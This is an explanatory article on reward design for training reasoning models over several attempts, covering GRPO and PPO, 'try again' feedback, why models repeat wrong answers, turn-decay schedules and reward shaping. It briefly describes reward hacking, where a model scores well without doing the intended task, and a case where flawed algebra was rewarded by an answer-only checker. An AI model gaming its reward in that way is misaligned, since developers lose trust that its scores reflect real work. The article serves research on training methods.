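# Reward design for multi-turn reasoning models: paying less for later answers and penalising repeated ones

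## How is a language model trained to solve a problem over several attempts?

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and an update makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. This training is usually single-turn, meaning that the model gets one attempt per problem and no feedback to respond to. But users often tell a model that its answer is wrong and ask for another, and since early 2025 several research groups have trained models on this kind of exchange. In this multi-turn training, the model receives a message such as "try again" after each wrong answer.

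Two additions to the reward are common when a model is trained to solve a problem over several attempts. One reduces the reward for a correct answer the later it comes, and the other subtracts a penalty when the model repeats an earlier answer. Both work through ordinary reinforcement learning.

### From a checked answer to an update

A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, the rule the model uses to choose its outputs is called the policy, and training adjusts it. The training program samples an attempt, called a rollout, from the current policy and gives it a numerical score, called the reward.

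*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used a reward for mathematics that was 1 if the final answer matched a reference answer and 0 if it did not. A second reward of equal weight went to responses that put their working inside designated tags, but nobody graded the working itself. The team left proofs out of the data because their correctness was hard to determine. During training, the model's average score on AIME 2024, an American competition exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

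The raw reward is a poor guide to how far the policy should move, because a correct answer is much more informative on a question the model nearly always gets wrong than on one it nearly always gets right. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the rollout's reward minus the expected reward. Training makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

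Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for tasks such as simulated robotics, learns it. Alongside the policy it trains a value function, which estimates the reward still to come from any given point. PPO also limits the size of each update. Write ρ for the probability of a token under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A for the advantage. PPO then maximises the average of

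min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once that token is 20% more likely than before. The limit matters a great deal. On seven robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all.

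For a language model the value function is usually a second network about as large as the first, which is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same question and takes the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

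that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four are correct, the figures become +0.58 for each correct rollout and −1.73 for the wrong one. If all four earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the group teaches the model nothing about the question. Some versions leave out the division: Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how such training assigns credit, defines GRPO by the subtraction alone.

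The choice between the two algorithms depends largely on the resources each requires. *DeepSeek-R1* compares them on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when run with a common default setting, but nearly as well after tuning. Multi-turn studies use both algorithms.

### Turning one question into an episode

Most collections of mathematics problems pair each question with a reference answer but contain no examples of anyone revising a wrong answer, and collecting such dialogues from real users is expensive. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, generate these dialogues automatically in a setup they call Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO).

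It starts with an ordinary question from the dataset. The model gives a complete response, and a program compares the answer with the reference. If the answer is wrong, the program appends the failed attempt and a message such as "try again" to the prompt, and the model responds to the longer prompt. One response followed by feedback is a turn. The turns spent on one problem form an episode, which ends at the first correct answer or when the model has used up its turn budget, the largest number of turns allowed. In symbols, the input at turn t is the question q followed by every earlier answer a and feedback message f:

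sₜ = (q, a₁, f₁, …, aₜ₋₁, fₜ₋₁)

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. The six multiples of 15 are in both groups, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. With a turn budget of five, an episode might run like this.

| Turn | Failed answers already in the prompt | New answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
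| 1 | none | 53, from adding 33 and 20 | wrong, "try again" |
| 2 | 53 | 48, from subtracting an overlap miscounted as five | wrong, "try again" |
| 3 | 53, 48 | 47, with the overlap counted correctly | correct, episode ends |

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole episode earns 1. With a limit of two turns, it would have earned 0.

The feedback is "unary" because it has only one possible value, "try again". A compiler can report which line of a program failed, but "try again" doesn't indicate where the reasoning went wrong. A correct answer ends the episode, so the word "correct" never appears in the prompt and every answer in the history is wrong. A model that makes full use of the history can at least rule those answers out.

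Liu and colleagues also include in the prompt the number of attempts remaining and a maximum length for each response (100 words in their printed examples). In their main experiments, they use PPO to train Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with about three billion parameters. Each of the 200 updates uses 16 rollouts on each of eight problems, for a total of 25,600 episodes. They train with budgets of one turn (single-turn training), five turns and ten turns. They treat the dataset as a source of final answers only, which is enough for reinforcement learning but rules out training the model to imitate worked solutions.

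Giving one score to a whole episode creates a problem that single attempts do not have, because GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout. If the episode in the table did better than its group, the update makes the wrong answers 53 and 48 more likely along with the right one. But the same wrong answers also appear in episodes that fail, where the update makes them less likely, and over many rollouts the effects unrelated to success cancel out. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) studies the same arrangement of repeated attempts that stop at success, and proves, for a close relative of GRPO, that one score per episode gives the right update on average. This signal is noisier than scoring each attempt by its own result together with the chance of a later success. PPO's value function can in principle distinguish the turns of an episode, and Liu and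 colleagues cite its finer-grained estimates as a reason for choosing PPO.

*Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Du and Fu, March 2025) describes an earlier form of training on repeated attempts. For each question, the program randomly sets the number of allowed attempts, from one to five. The prompt includes the number of attempts left, updated after every failure. The starting number varies because a model with one attempt should answer carefully, while a model with five can try something less certain first. The reward was +1 for a correct answer at any attempt, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 otherwise. Chung and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 8,000 questions.

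### Counting successes and turns

Three measures recur in this research. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts, each starting from the question alone, is correct. Succ@k, which Ildiz and colleagues call Verification@K, is the share of problems that the model solves within k successive turns, with feedback between turns. Average turns is the mean number of turns per episode.

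Pass@k and Succ@k both allow k answers and require only one of them to be right. Liu and colleagues compare the two directly, scoring their single-turn baseline by Pass@k and their multi-turn model by Succ@k. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, object to this comparison because later attempts in a multi-turn test come with a list of answers already known to be wrong, which by itself leaves fewer answers to choose from.

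A multiple-choice question with four options shows how large the effect can be. A model with no knowledge of the subject that guesses at random four times, independently, has a 1 − (3/4)⁴ chance, or about 68%, of picking the right option at least once. If the same model is told after each miss that it was wrong, and never repeats a guess, it always succeeds within four turns. Elimination helps less on open-ended problems, which have far more possible answers, but it still helps whenever the model is uncertain between a few candidates.

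Succ@k can also be lower than Pass@k. If a model repeats its first answer at every turn, its Succ@5 is no higher than its Succ@1, while five independent samples from the same model might include a correct answer. Liu and colleagues prove that the best policy with access to the history does at least as well as the best policy without it, because a policy can ignore the history. But a particular trained model may do worse after reading its own failed attempts. Pass@k also depends on the randomness of sampling. If the model always picks its most probable token, its k attempts are essentially identical.

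Average turns also has to be interpreted carefully, because it includes failed episodes. If a model has up to five turns for each of ten problems, and it solves six at the first turn, two at the second and never solves the other two, then Succ@1 is 60%, Succ@5 is 80%, and the average is (6 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 5) / 10 = 2.0 turns. Half the turns were spent on the two problems it failed. If it had solved one of those at the fifth turn, Succ@5 would have been 90%, but the average would still have been 2.0.

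A low average number of attempts therefore doesn't prove that a model is better. Ildiz and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems, allowing two attempts at each. The method that rewarded each attempt only by its own result led to the fewest attempts per problem. A method that weighted attempts by their effect on eventual success led to slightly more attempts and more solved problems, mainly because the second attempts were better.

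### What the reward is meant to encourage

Reward hacking is when a model scores well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. DeepSeek-AI observed that learned reward models, which are networks trained to grade responses, were open to reward hacking in large-scale training, so it rejected them for its reasoning tasks. A program that compares an answer with a reference is harder to exploit, but it checks only the answer.

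Liu and colleagues print an episode in which faulty reasoning passed such a check. The question, garbled in the dataset, asked for an unknown entry X in a two-by-two matrix and gave the matrix's inverse as "17", although the inverse of a matrix is another matrix. The model first objected that the problem was inconsistent. After being told "incorrect", it guessed that 17 must be the determinant, and at the third turn it solved 7X + 3 = 17 to get X = 2. It then wrote down an inverse with a wrong entry. The reference answer was 2, so the episode earned its reward. The update therefore reinforced the faulty algebra along with the correct number, though it would be harsh to call this hacking, given the question.

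With a reward of 1 for any correct answer, a model receives the same reward for succeeding on the fifth turn as on the first, and five identical wrong answers are penalised no more than five different ones. Liu and colleagues want to change both. They use a decaying reward to encourage the model to need few turns, which they call minimality, and a penalty on repeated answers to encourage it to vary its next attempt after a failure, which they call diversity.

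Researchers disagree about whether the reward should be lower for later answers. Chung and colleagues deliberately applied no discount for later attempts, so that the model could explore early on without being penalised. Their formula is less clear, because they write the objective as a sum of rewards over turns. Read literally, this would subtract half a point for every well-formed wrong answer along the way, which would penalise using more turns.

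## Why do models repeat a wrong answer after being told to try again?

Models often repeat wrong answers, so it matters whether a reward treats five identical wrong answers like five different ones. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on single attempts, gave it five turns per problem, and examined the problems it failed on every turn. In nearly 70% of these, it gave the same answer all five times. The share among all problems would be lower, because every problem on which the model repeats one wrong answer five times is among those it failed.

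In one published episode, the question assigns values to the letters of the alphabet from a repeating pattern with one unknown entry, X. After single-turn training, the model answered 2 on all five turns, and its working was word for word the same from the second turn on. Before any reinforcement learning, the model had answered 2, 0, −1, 1 and −1. The correct answer is 1, which appears in the second cycle of the pattern given in the question, but the checker marked that answer wrong, perhaps because the model wrote "X = 1". The model did behave differently after training, but the episode from before reinforcement learning should have ended in success at the fourth turn.

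Liu and colleagues also compared released models with the same models before reinforcement learning. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are modified forms of GRPO.

| Training method | Model size (parameters) | Effective answers before | Effective answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32 billion | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6% | 51.7% |

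The share fell in every pair, but the table can't be used to rank the algorithms because the models also differ in size and starting point. The smaller models repeated themselves heavily before this training, so reinforcement learning seems to worsen an existing problem. The 15.4% figure is too low for five-turn episodes, where a model that never changes its answer still gives one effective answer in five, or 20%. It must come from longer episodes or a different way of counting.

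### Repetition by chance

The explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on a few answers, so that a second sample is likely to match the first. Write q(y) for the probability of answer y. Two independent samples both equal y with probability q(y)², so the chance that they agree on some answer, called the collision probability, is

Coll(q) = Σ q(y)²

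Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and is defined as H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y). The collision probability is the average value of q(y) when the model itself draws y. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, which here is −H(q). Therefore

Coll(q) ≥ exp(−H(q))

and a model with low entropy cannot have a low collision probability. Here are two distributions over five possible answers:

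| | Peaked | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | 0.80, then 0.05 four times | 0.20 five times |
| Entropy | 0.78 | 1.61 |
| Lower bound, exp(−H) | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Chance that two samples agree | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Expected distinct answers in five samples | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Chance that all five samples agree | 33% | 0.2% |

Even the flat distribution produces repeats. But the peaked one gives five identical answers only a third of the time, and independent sampling would do so 70% of the time only if the leading answer had a probability of about 93%. The leading answer may be that likely on some failed problems. Where it isn't, something other than chance is making the later answers match the first.

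As entropy falls, the lower bound on the probability of repetition rises. Liu and colleagues write that the probability itself is forced to rise, which doesn't follow. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.6 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.4 equally. The entropy is 3.4, and two samples agree 36% of the time. With ten equally likely answers, the entropy is lower, at 2.3, yet two samples agree only 10% of the time.

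The paper's appendix also gives a supposedly tighter result, the equality Coll(q) = exp(−H(q) − D(q‖u)), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the uniform distribution u over the same n answers. This divergence equals log n − H(q), so the right-hand side reduces to 1/n for every q, which is correct only when q is uniform. For the peaked example it gives 0.20, while the true value is 0.65 and the original bound was already 0.46. The exact identity is Coll(q) = exp(−H₂(q)), where H₂(q) = −log Σ q(y)² is the Rényi entropy of order 2, which gives more weight to the most likely answers. The mistake doesn't affect the original inequality.

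### Does reinforcement learning concentrate the answers?

The argument depends on entropy over final answers, but many studies of reinforcement learning report entropy over tokens. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) defines the two separately. Token entropy can be high while answer entropy is low, since a model may vary its wording a great deal and still arrive at the same number every time.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) measures the entropy of final answers from two small Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning, using 256 responses per question. Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, even on questions the original model almost never solved. On the harder questions, the trained model often settled on a wrong answer. Those questions have few correct responses to reinforce, so this concentration on fewer answers presumably carries over from questions where the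 model did earn rewards.

This supports the premise, but entropy is only part of the explanation. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests this by raising the trained model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its sampling is) until its output entropy matches the original model's. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the original model's. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links lower entropy to less diverse responses, but reports that performance can keep improving without a drop in entropy. In its experiments, three factors influenced entropy during training: the clipping threshold, updates on rollouts from older versions of the policy, and the diversity of the training data.

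Total entropy can also be misleading. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) argues that what matters is how uncertainty is divided between correct and incorrect outcomes and among solution strategies. A model that is nearly certain of the right answer has very low entropy but almost never reaches a second turn, so low entropy is harmful on repeated attempts only when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

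### The failed attempt in the prompt

The collision argument assumes that the model ignores the conversation and draws every answer from the same distribution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, which they make because single-turn training does not guarantee any ability to use earlier turns. If this assumption were accurate, a model would repeat its last wrong answer about as often as that answer appears in fresh, independent samples.

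Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, using two released models and the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. The prompt contained the model's previous response and a message that it was incorrect, which is close to unary feedback. Qwen3-8B repeated its last wrong answer 60.9% of the time, although that answer made up only 16.6% of independent samples for the same problem. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the figures were 56.0% and 21.0%. Both models therefore respond to the conversation by repeating their wrong answer more often.

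Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt to see which was responsible. The rates below are averages per problem, so they differ somewhat from those above. Hiding the previous response while keeping the verdict cut Qwen3-8B's repeats from 51.6% to 12.4% and raised its rate of correct next answers from 30.9% to 53.0%. Hiding the verdict instead raised repeats from 52.5% to 65.0%. The word "incorrect" therefore reduces repeats, but the text of the failed attempt increases them by more. More informative feedback can offset that increase. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks where the prompt included the failed tests, Olmo repeated an error 36.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% for independent samples.

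Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found a similar effect in six much smaller models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on commands for simulated office software. Gumaan computed the probability each model gave to four candidate commands (the correct one, one that had failed and two other wrong ones) rather than letting the models act. Adding the failed command and its error message to the transcript raised that command's average share of the probability from 0.06 to 0.54. To separate the effects of the command's text and the error message, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral acknowledgement, and attributes 83% of the increase to the command's text. Telling the models not to repeat failed commands did not measurably change this probability, and a second identical failure raised it further. If the same holds for mathematics answers, each time a model repeats a wrong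 answer, it becomes more likely to repeat it again.

Deleting the failed attempt can increase repetition instead of reducing it. In Gumaan's tests of a 0.5-billion-parameter model acting freely, deletion raised the share of failed commands that were exact repeats from 31% to 80%. The model always chose its most probable token, so restoring the original prompt reproduced the original output. Chen and colleagues sampled at random, so the restored prompt could produce a different answer. A repetition rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sampling temperature.

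Larger models have the problem too. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama and Claude models up to ten attempts, with detailed feedback from a model that had access to the correct answer. On multiple-choice questions, the models often stayed with one or two options instead of eliminating them. On five-digit multiplication, the average token probability of a first response did not predict final accuracy, whereas confident models should have been the hardest to correct if a peaked distribution were the whole cause. This is only indirect evidence against the entropy account, because the comparison used token probability rather than the probability of an answer, and final accuracy rather than the number of repeats.

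Liu and colleagues say a policy that cannot learn from feedback will inevitably repeat itself, but released models differ widely in how they respond when challenged. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), the GPT and Phi models kept roughly 72% to 92% of their wrong answers when a user questioned them, while the DeepSeek model corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers to answerable questions.

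The evidence points to two causes. A model's answers are concentrated on a few options, so a repeat is likely even without a conversation, and the text of a failed attempt makes it even more likely. It is unclear how much reinforcement learning adds to the copying, because both Chen and colleagues and Gumaan tested finished models and did not compare them with versions from before reinforcement learning.

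### What a model could do with its failures

Liu and colleagues' second argument is about what a model could gain by using the conversation. They call a policy parallel if it draws every answer from the question alone, and sequential if it can also use the record of failed answers. As in the earlier multiple-choice example, a sequential policy can rule out those answers, which amounts to sampling without replacement.

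If the answer with probability 0.80 in the peaked distribution is wrong and one of the four with probability 0.05 is correct, a parallel policy, which samples independently, has a 5% chance of success on each turn, or 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% over five turns. A model that instead discards each failed answer and rescales the rest will most likely start with the 0.80 answer. The correct answer then holds 0.05 of the remaining 0.20, so its chance on the second turn is 25%. If the model keeps missing, the chance rises to 33%, then 50%, then 100% on the fifth turn. Averaged over every possible first answer, the chance of success within two turns is 26%, compared with 10% for the parallel policy.

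This example shows much more than the theorem that the best sequential policy does at least as well as the best parallel one. If a problem's answer is known, the best policy of either kind gives it on the first turn, so both succeed every time and neither has an advantage. The sequential policy does better only when both start with the same uncertainty and it uses its failures well. The appendix assumes that its chance of success on each turn is at least the parallel policy's. On MATH-500, however, showing Qwen3-8B the failed response made its next answer less likely to be correct.

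Liu, Song and colleagues found that a model with single-turn training had similar accuracy over eight turns to its Pass@8 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They used a temperature of 0, at which Pass@8 is in effect a single attempt, so seven further turns with feedback seem to have added little to the first.

A model can also avoid old answers without finding the right one. When Gumaan blocked the small model from writing any command that had already failed, exact repeats dropped from 31% to 8% of failed commands, but its success rate stayed at 42% of tasks. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), which studies models revising text to meet exact requirements, runs with more repetition were less likely to succeed later. The paper presents repetition as a predictor of failure, not a proven cause, and a model may repeat itself because it has no better answer.

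In single-turn training, no prompt includes a failed attempt, so nothing directly rewards a model for using one. Multi-turn training includes failed attempts, but it can reinforce a change of answer only if some rollout makes the change and succeeds. If every rollout repeats the wrong answer 53 until the turns run out, all the rewards are 0 and GRPO has nothing to learn from. A rollout that moves from 53 to 48, which is also wrong, and stops there earns 0 too, although it has ruled out one more answer. A repetition penalty is meant to give that rollout a higher reward than one that only repeats 53.

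## How does a reward that falls with each turn work?

Turn decay changes only the reward for a correct answer, and a failed episode still gets zero. Liu and colleagues make the reward depend on n, the turn at which the correct answer comes. They compare exponential, linear and constant (no decay) schedules. The table adds a logarithmic schedule that they did not test. Search-engine evaluation uses the same logarithmic formula to give less credit for relevant results further down the page.

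| Schedule | Formula | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.5ⁿ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Linear | 1 − 0.2(n − 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Logarithmic | 1 / log₂(n + 1) | 1 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the exponential schedule, each extra turn halves the reward, so a success on the fifth turn earns a sixteenth of what it would on the first. The linear schedule subtracts 0.2 each turn, which is a fifth of the reward at the second turn but half of what remains at the fifth. Under the logarithmic schedule, the proportional cut shrinks over time: the second turn removes 37% of the reward, and the fifth removes 10% of what remains. The linear formula reaches zero at turn six, and Liu and colleagues hold it there. With a limit of ten turns, a success on the seventh would therefore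 earn no more than a failure.

The exponential schedule also starts at 0.5 rather than 1, because its exponent is n rather than n − 1. This alone doesn't change which behaviour is best, since doubling every reward preserves their order. It does matter when the reward includes another term. For example, a penalty of 0.1 is a fifth of the reward for a correct first answer under this schedule, but a tenth under the others.

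### Which behaviour earns more

Suppose a model has three candidate answers to a problem, one of which must be right, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It never repeats an answer, so it always succeeds within three turns. With a constant reward it earns 1 whatever order it tries them in. With exponential decay, trying the likeliest first earns on average

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.35

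and the reverse order earns

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.2375

Trying the most likely answer first takes 1.7 turns on average, and the reverse order takes 2.3. If the model uses each order half the time, its average reward is 0.294. Episodes that start with the most likely answer have an average advantage of +0.056 and those in reverse order have −0.056, so training shifts the model towards the first order. Under a constant reward, both average advantages are zero and training favours neither order.

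Under any schedule that falls at every turn, the average reward is highest when likelier answers come first. This is because swapping two neighbouring answers changes the average by the difference between their probabilities times the difference between the two turns' rewards. In this example, the better order averages 0.86 against 0.74 under the linear schedule, and 0.79 against 0.64 under the logarithmic one, so the choice of schedule affects only how strongly training favours that order.

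The choice of schedule matters much more when a model can be either quick or reliable. Suppose a quick policy solves a share p of problems on the first turn and never solves the rest, while a reliable policy solves every problem on the second turn. Exponential decay gives the quick policy an average reward of 0.5p and the reliable one 0.25, so the quick policy earns more when p exceeds 50%. Training could favour a model that fails on 49% of problems over one that fails on none. To earn more, the quick policy would need to solve more than 63% of problems under the logarithmic schedule and more than 80% under the linear one, and it could never earn more under a constant reward.

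Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, work out when a discount is mild enough to avoid this. They discount tokens, but the algebra is the same for turns. Let p be a policy's probability of success, L the average length of its successful episodes and γ the discount per step. For γ close to 1, the average discounted reward is approximately

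p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

As γ approaches 1, the second factor does too, and the policy with the highest p wins. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, there is a threshold below 1 above which discounting only breaks ties between policies that succeed equally often. The threshold depends on the problem and the policies available. In the comparison above, the reliable policy would win with a decay factor of 0.95 unless the quick one solved more than 95% of problems. A factor of 0.5 is too far below 1 for discounting to act only as a tie-breaker.

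It is less clear how often a model faces such a choice when retrying mathematics problems. After a bare "try again", a wrong answer mainly rules out one option, so giving the best available answer first usually doesn't hurt later attempts. Liu and colleagues did find similar success rates for the three schedules they compared. The conflict should be greater when feedback is informative, as in programming, because a rough first attempt can reveal errors that lead to a much better second one.

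All the schedules in the table also give a second-turn success the same reward on easy and hard problems. *LEAP* (Li, Chen and Tang, 2026) replaces the schedule with a ranking. For each problem, it samples a group of rollouts and ranks them by the turn at which they succeeded, with failures last. A rollout's reward is the number of rollouts ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, divided by the number of other rollouts in the group. If one rollout in a group of eight succeeds on the first turn, two succeed on the second and five fail, each second-turn success earns (5 − 1)/7 = +0.57. If five succeed on the first turn, two succeed on the second and one fails, each second-turn success earns (1 − 5)/7 = −0.57. The ranking removes the need to choose a decay factor, but it gives some correct answers a negative reward.

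Li and colleagues tested the ranking on KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks. First-turn accuracy was 70.0%, the same as with ordinary multi-turn GRPO, while accuracy within three turns was 80.8%, compared with 79.2% for GRPO. The gain is four tasks out of 250, small enough to be chance.

### Turns, tokens and steps

Turn decay counts turns, so their length doesn't affect the reward. Under the exponential schedule, a correct first answer earns 0.5 whether the model wrote 50 words before it or 5,000. A model can therefore earn more by doing more work within each turn, for example by testing all three candidates in its reasoning before answering. Liu and colleagues intend this, and they interpret the fall in turns as a sign of more systematic thinking before each answer. Their prompts also set a maximum response length, which limits how much a model can write. Without such a limit, a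 model could use fewer turns and still produce more text overall.

Ayoub and colleagues instead multiply the reward for correctness by γ raised to the number of reasoning tokens, excluding the tokens of the final answer. If γ were 0.9999, a correct answer after 1,000 reasoning tokens would earn 0.90 and one after 5,000 would earn 0.61. They don't discount the separate reward for correct formatting, so that a model still has an incentive to format its answers correctly when it reasons for longer.

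Turn decay is easy to confuse with PPO's own discount, particularly because Liu and colleagues write γ for both. Their PPO runs compute advantages by Generalized Advantage Estimation, which adds up, from each token onwards, how much better the episode went than the value function predicted. The discount in this method determines how much weight distant rewards get. Liu and colleagues set both this discount and a companion parameter, λ, to 1.0, so the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage at any point is the episode's final reward minus the value predicted at that point. A discount of 0.99 per token would have given a token 300 places before the end about 5% of the reward, heavily penalising length.

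With that discount at 1, the value function can still attribute the reward lost on a wasted turn to that turn. In the earlier example, the model tries its most likely answer first. If its value function has learned the correct averages, it predicts a reward of 0.35 at the start. After one failure, the remaining answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the prediction drops to 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.20. If the second answer is right, the episode's reward is 0.25. Subtracting each prediction from that reward gives an advantage of −0.10 for the first turn and +0.05 for the second, so the update makes the wrong answer less likely and the successful revision more likely. GRPO would give both turns the same advantage, which can be negative when the success comes late.

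A fixed penalty per turn can give successful episodes the same reward as linear decay, but it also applies to failed ones. Suppose every turn after the first carries a penalty of 0.2. A success on turn n still earns 1 − 0.2(n − 1), but an episode that fails after five turns earns −0.8 instead of 0. On the fifth turn, success is worth 1.0 more than failure under the fixed penalty and only 0.2 more under linear decay, so the fixed penalty preserves the full incentive to solve a problem late. In the earlier comparison, the quick policy would have to solve 89% of problems to match the reliable one, compared with 80% under linear decay.

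If a model can end an episode itself, a fixed penalty per turn rewards giving up on hard problems, because stopping early avoids the penalties for the remaining turns. Under turn decay, giving up early gains nothing, because a failure earns zero at any length. Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty per step as equivalent to discounting. The two are equivalent in that both put success first and length second, but a fixed penalty also lowers the reward for longer failures.

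### Why turn decay changes the best policy

Liu and colleagues describe their schedules as reward shaping. In reinforcement learning, this term often refers to extra rewards that help a learner find good behaviour sooner without changing which behaviour is best. However, extra rewards can also change which behaviour is best. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for each move. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points overall and a step back loses 1. Each round trip then earns 1 point, so the bicycle does better by circling forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards its goal and not penalised for driving away, went round in circles 20 to 50 metres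 in radius.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids the problem. Assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for every move from s to a new state s′ add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount of the original problem. If each step towards the goal raises the bicycle's potential by 3 and γ is 1, a step forward gains 3 and a step back loses 3. The round trip costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

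The proof uses Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Adding a potential-based bonus changes this value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) depends only on the state, the value of every action in that state changes by the same amount, and the best action remains the best. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding the bonus produces the same updates as starting with different value estimates.

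Turn decay is not a potential-based bonus. Compared with a constant reward of 1 for success, the exponential schedule adds −0.5 to an episode that succeeds on the first turn, −0.75 to one that succeeds on the second, −0.875 to one that succeeds on the third, and nothing to a failure. With γ = 1, a potential-based bonus would add the same total to all of them. The intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the final potential minus the starting one. The starting potential is the same for every episode because they all start from the same question, and the theorem requires the final potential to be zero.

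A potential-based bonus therefore could not have separated the two orders of trying in the three-answer example, because both earn 1 under a constant reward and would stay tied. Turn decay breaks the tie by changing the objective, as its designers intend, but that change also lets the quick policy beat the reliable one. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows, conversely, that without further knowledge of the environment, any change to the reward other than rescaling or a potential-based bonus can make a worse policy optimal. Whether turn decay does so depends on how steep the schedule is and which policies the model can learn.

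### Giving earlier turns a share of the credit

Under Liu and colleagues' reward, an episode that succeeds on the third turn earns 0.125, and that figure is the basis for updating all three turns. A different arrangement lets the final turn keep the full reward and gives earlier turns less. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent trained this way, which searches the web and averages 23 reasoning steps per task. If a run of T steps ends in a correct answer with reward r, step i receives

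r · γ^(T − i)

With γ = 0.95, for example, the first step of a five-step run receives 0.81 of the reward r, while the first step of a 23-step run receives 0.32. The last step receives all of r in both cases. Training therefore favours opening moves that lead to short successful runs.

With exponential decay, the two arrangements favour the same behaviour, because in both, finishing one turn later multiplies the reward for any given turn by γ. They differ in how much weight each turn carries in training. Under 0.5ⁿ, a model that answers correctly on the fifth turn receives a reward of only 0.031, so it learns little about how to recover after four failures. Under Moonshot AI's formula, the correct fifth turn gets the full reward. This partly addresses the concern that led Chung and colleagues to leave later answers undiscounted, although early exploratory turns still receive less.

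Li and colleagues combine a similar rule with their ranking, but apply the discount only to rollouts with a positive advantage. When the advantage is negative, every turn receives the full amount. They reason that the later turns of a successful rollout are often closest to the repair that worked, and that there is no reason to reduce the penalty for any turn of a failed one.

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) also passes credit from later turns back to earlier ones, but for a different purpose. It trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. A correct kernel can always be made faster, so the episode continues after the first success. At each turn the model sees its earlier kernels, summaries of its reasoning and the test results. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores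 0.3 plus its speed relative to the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used software library.

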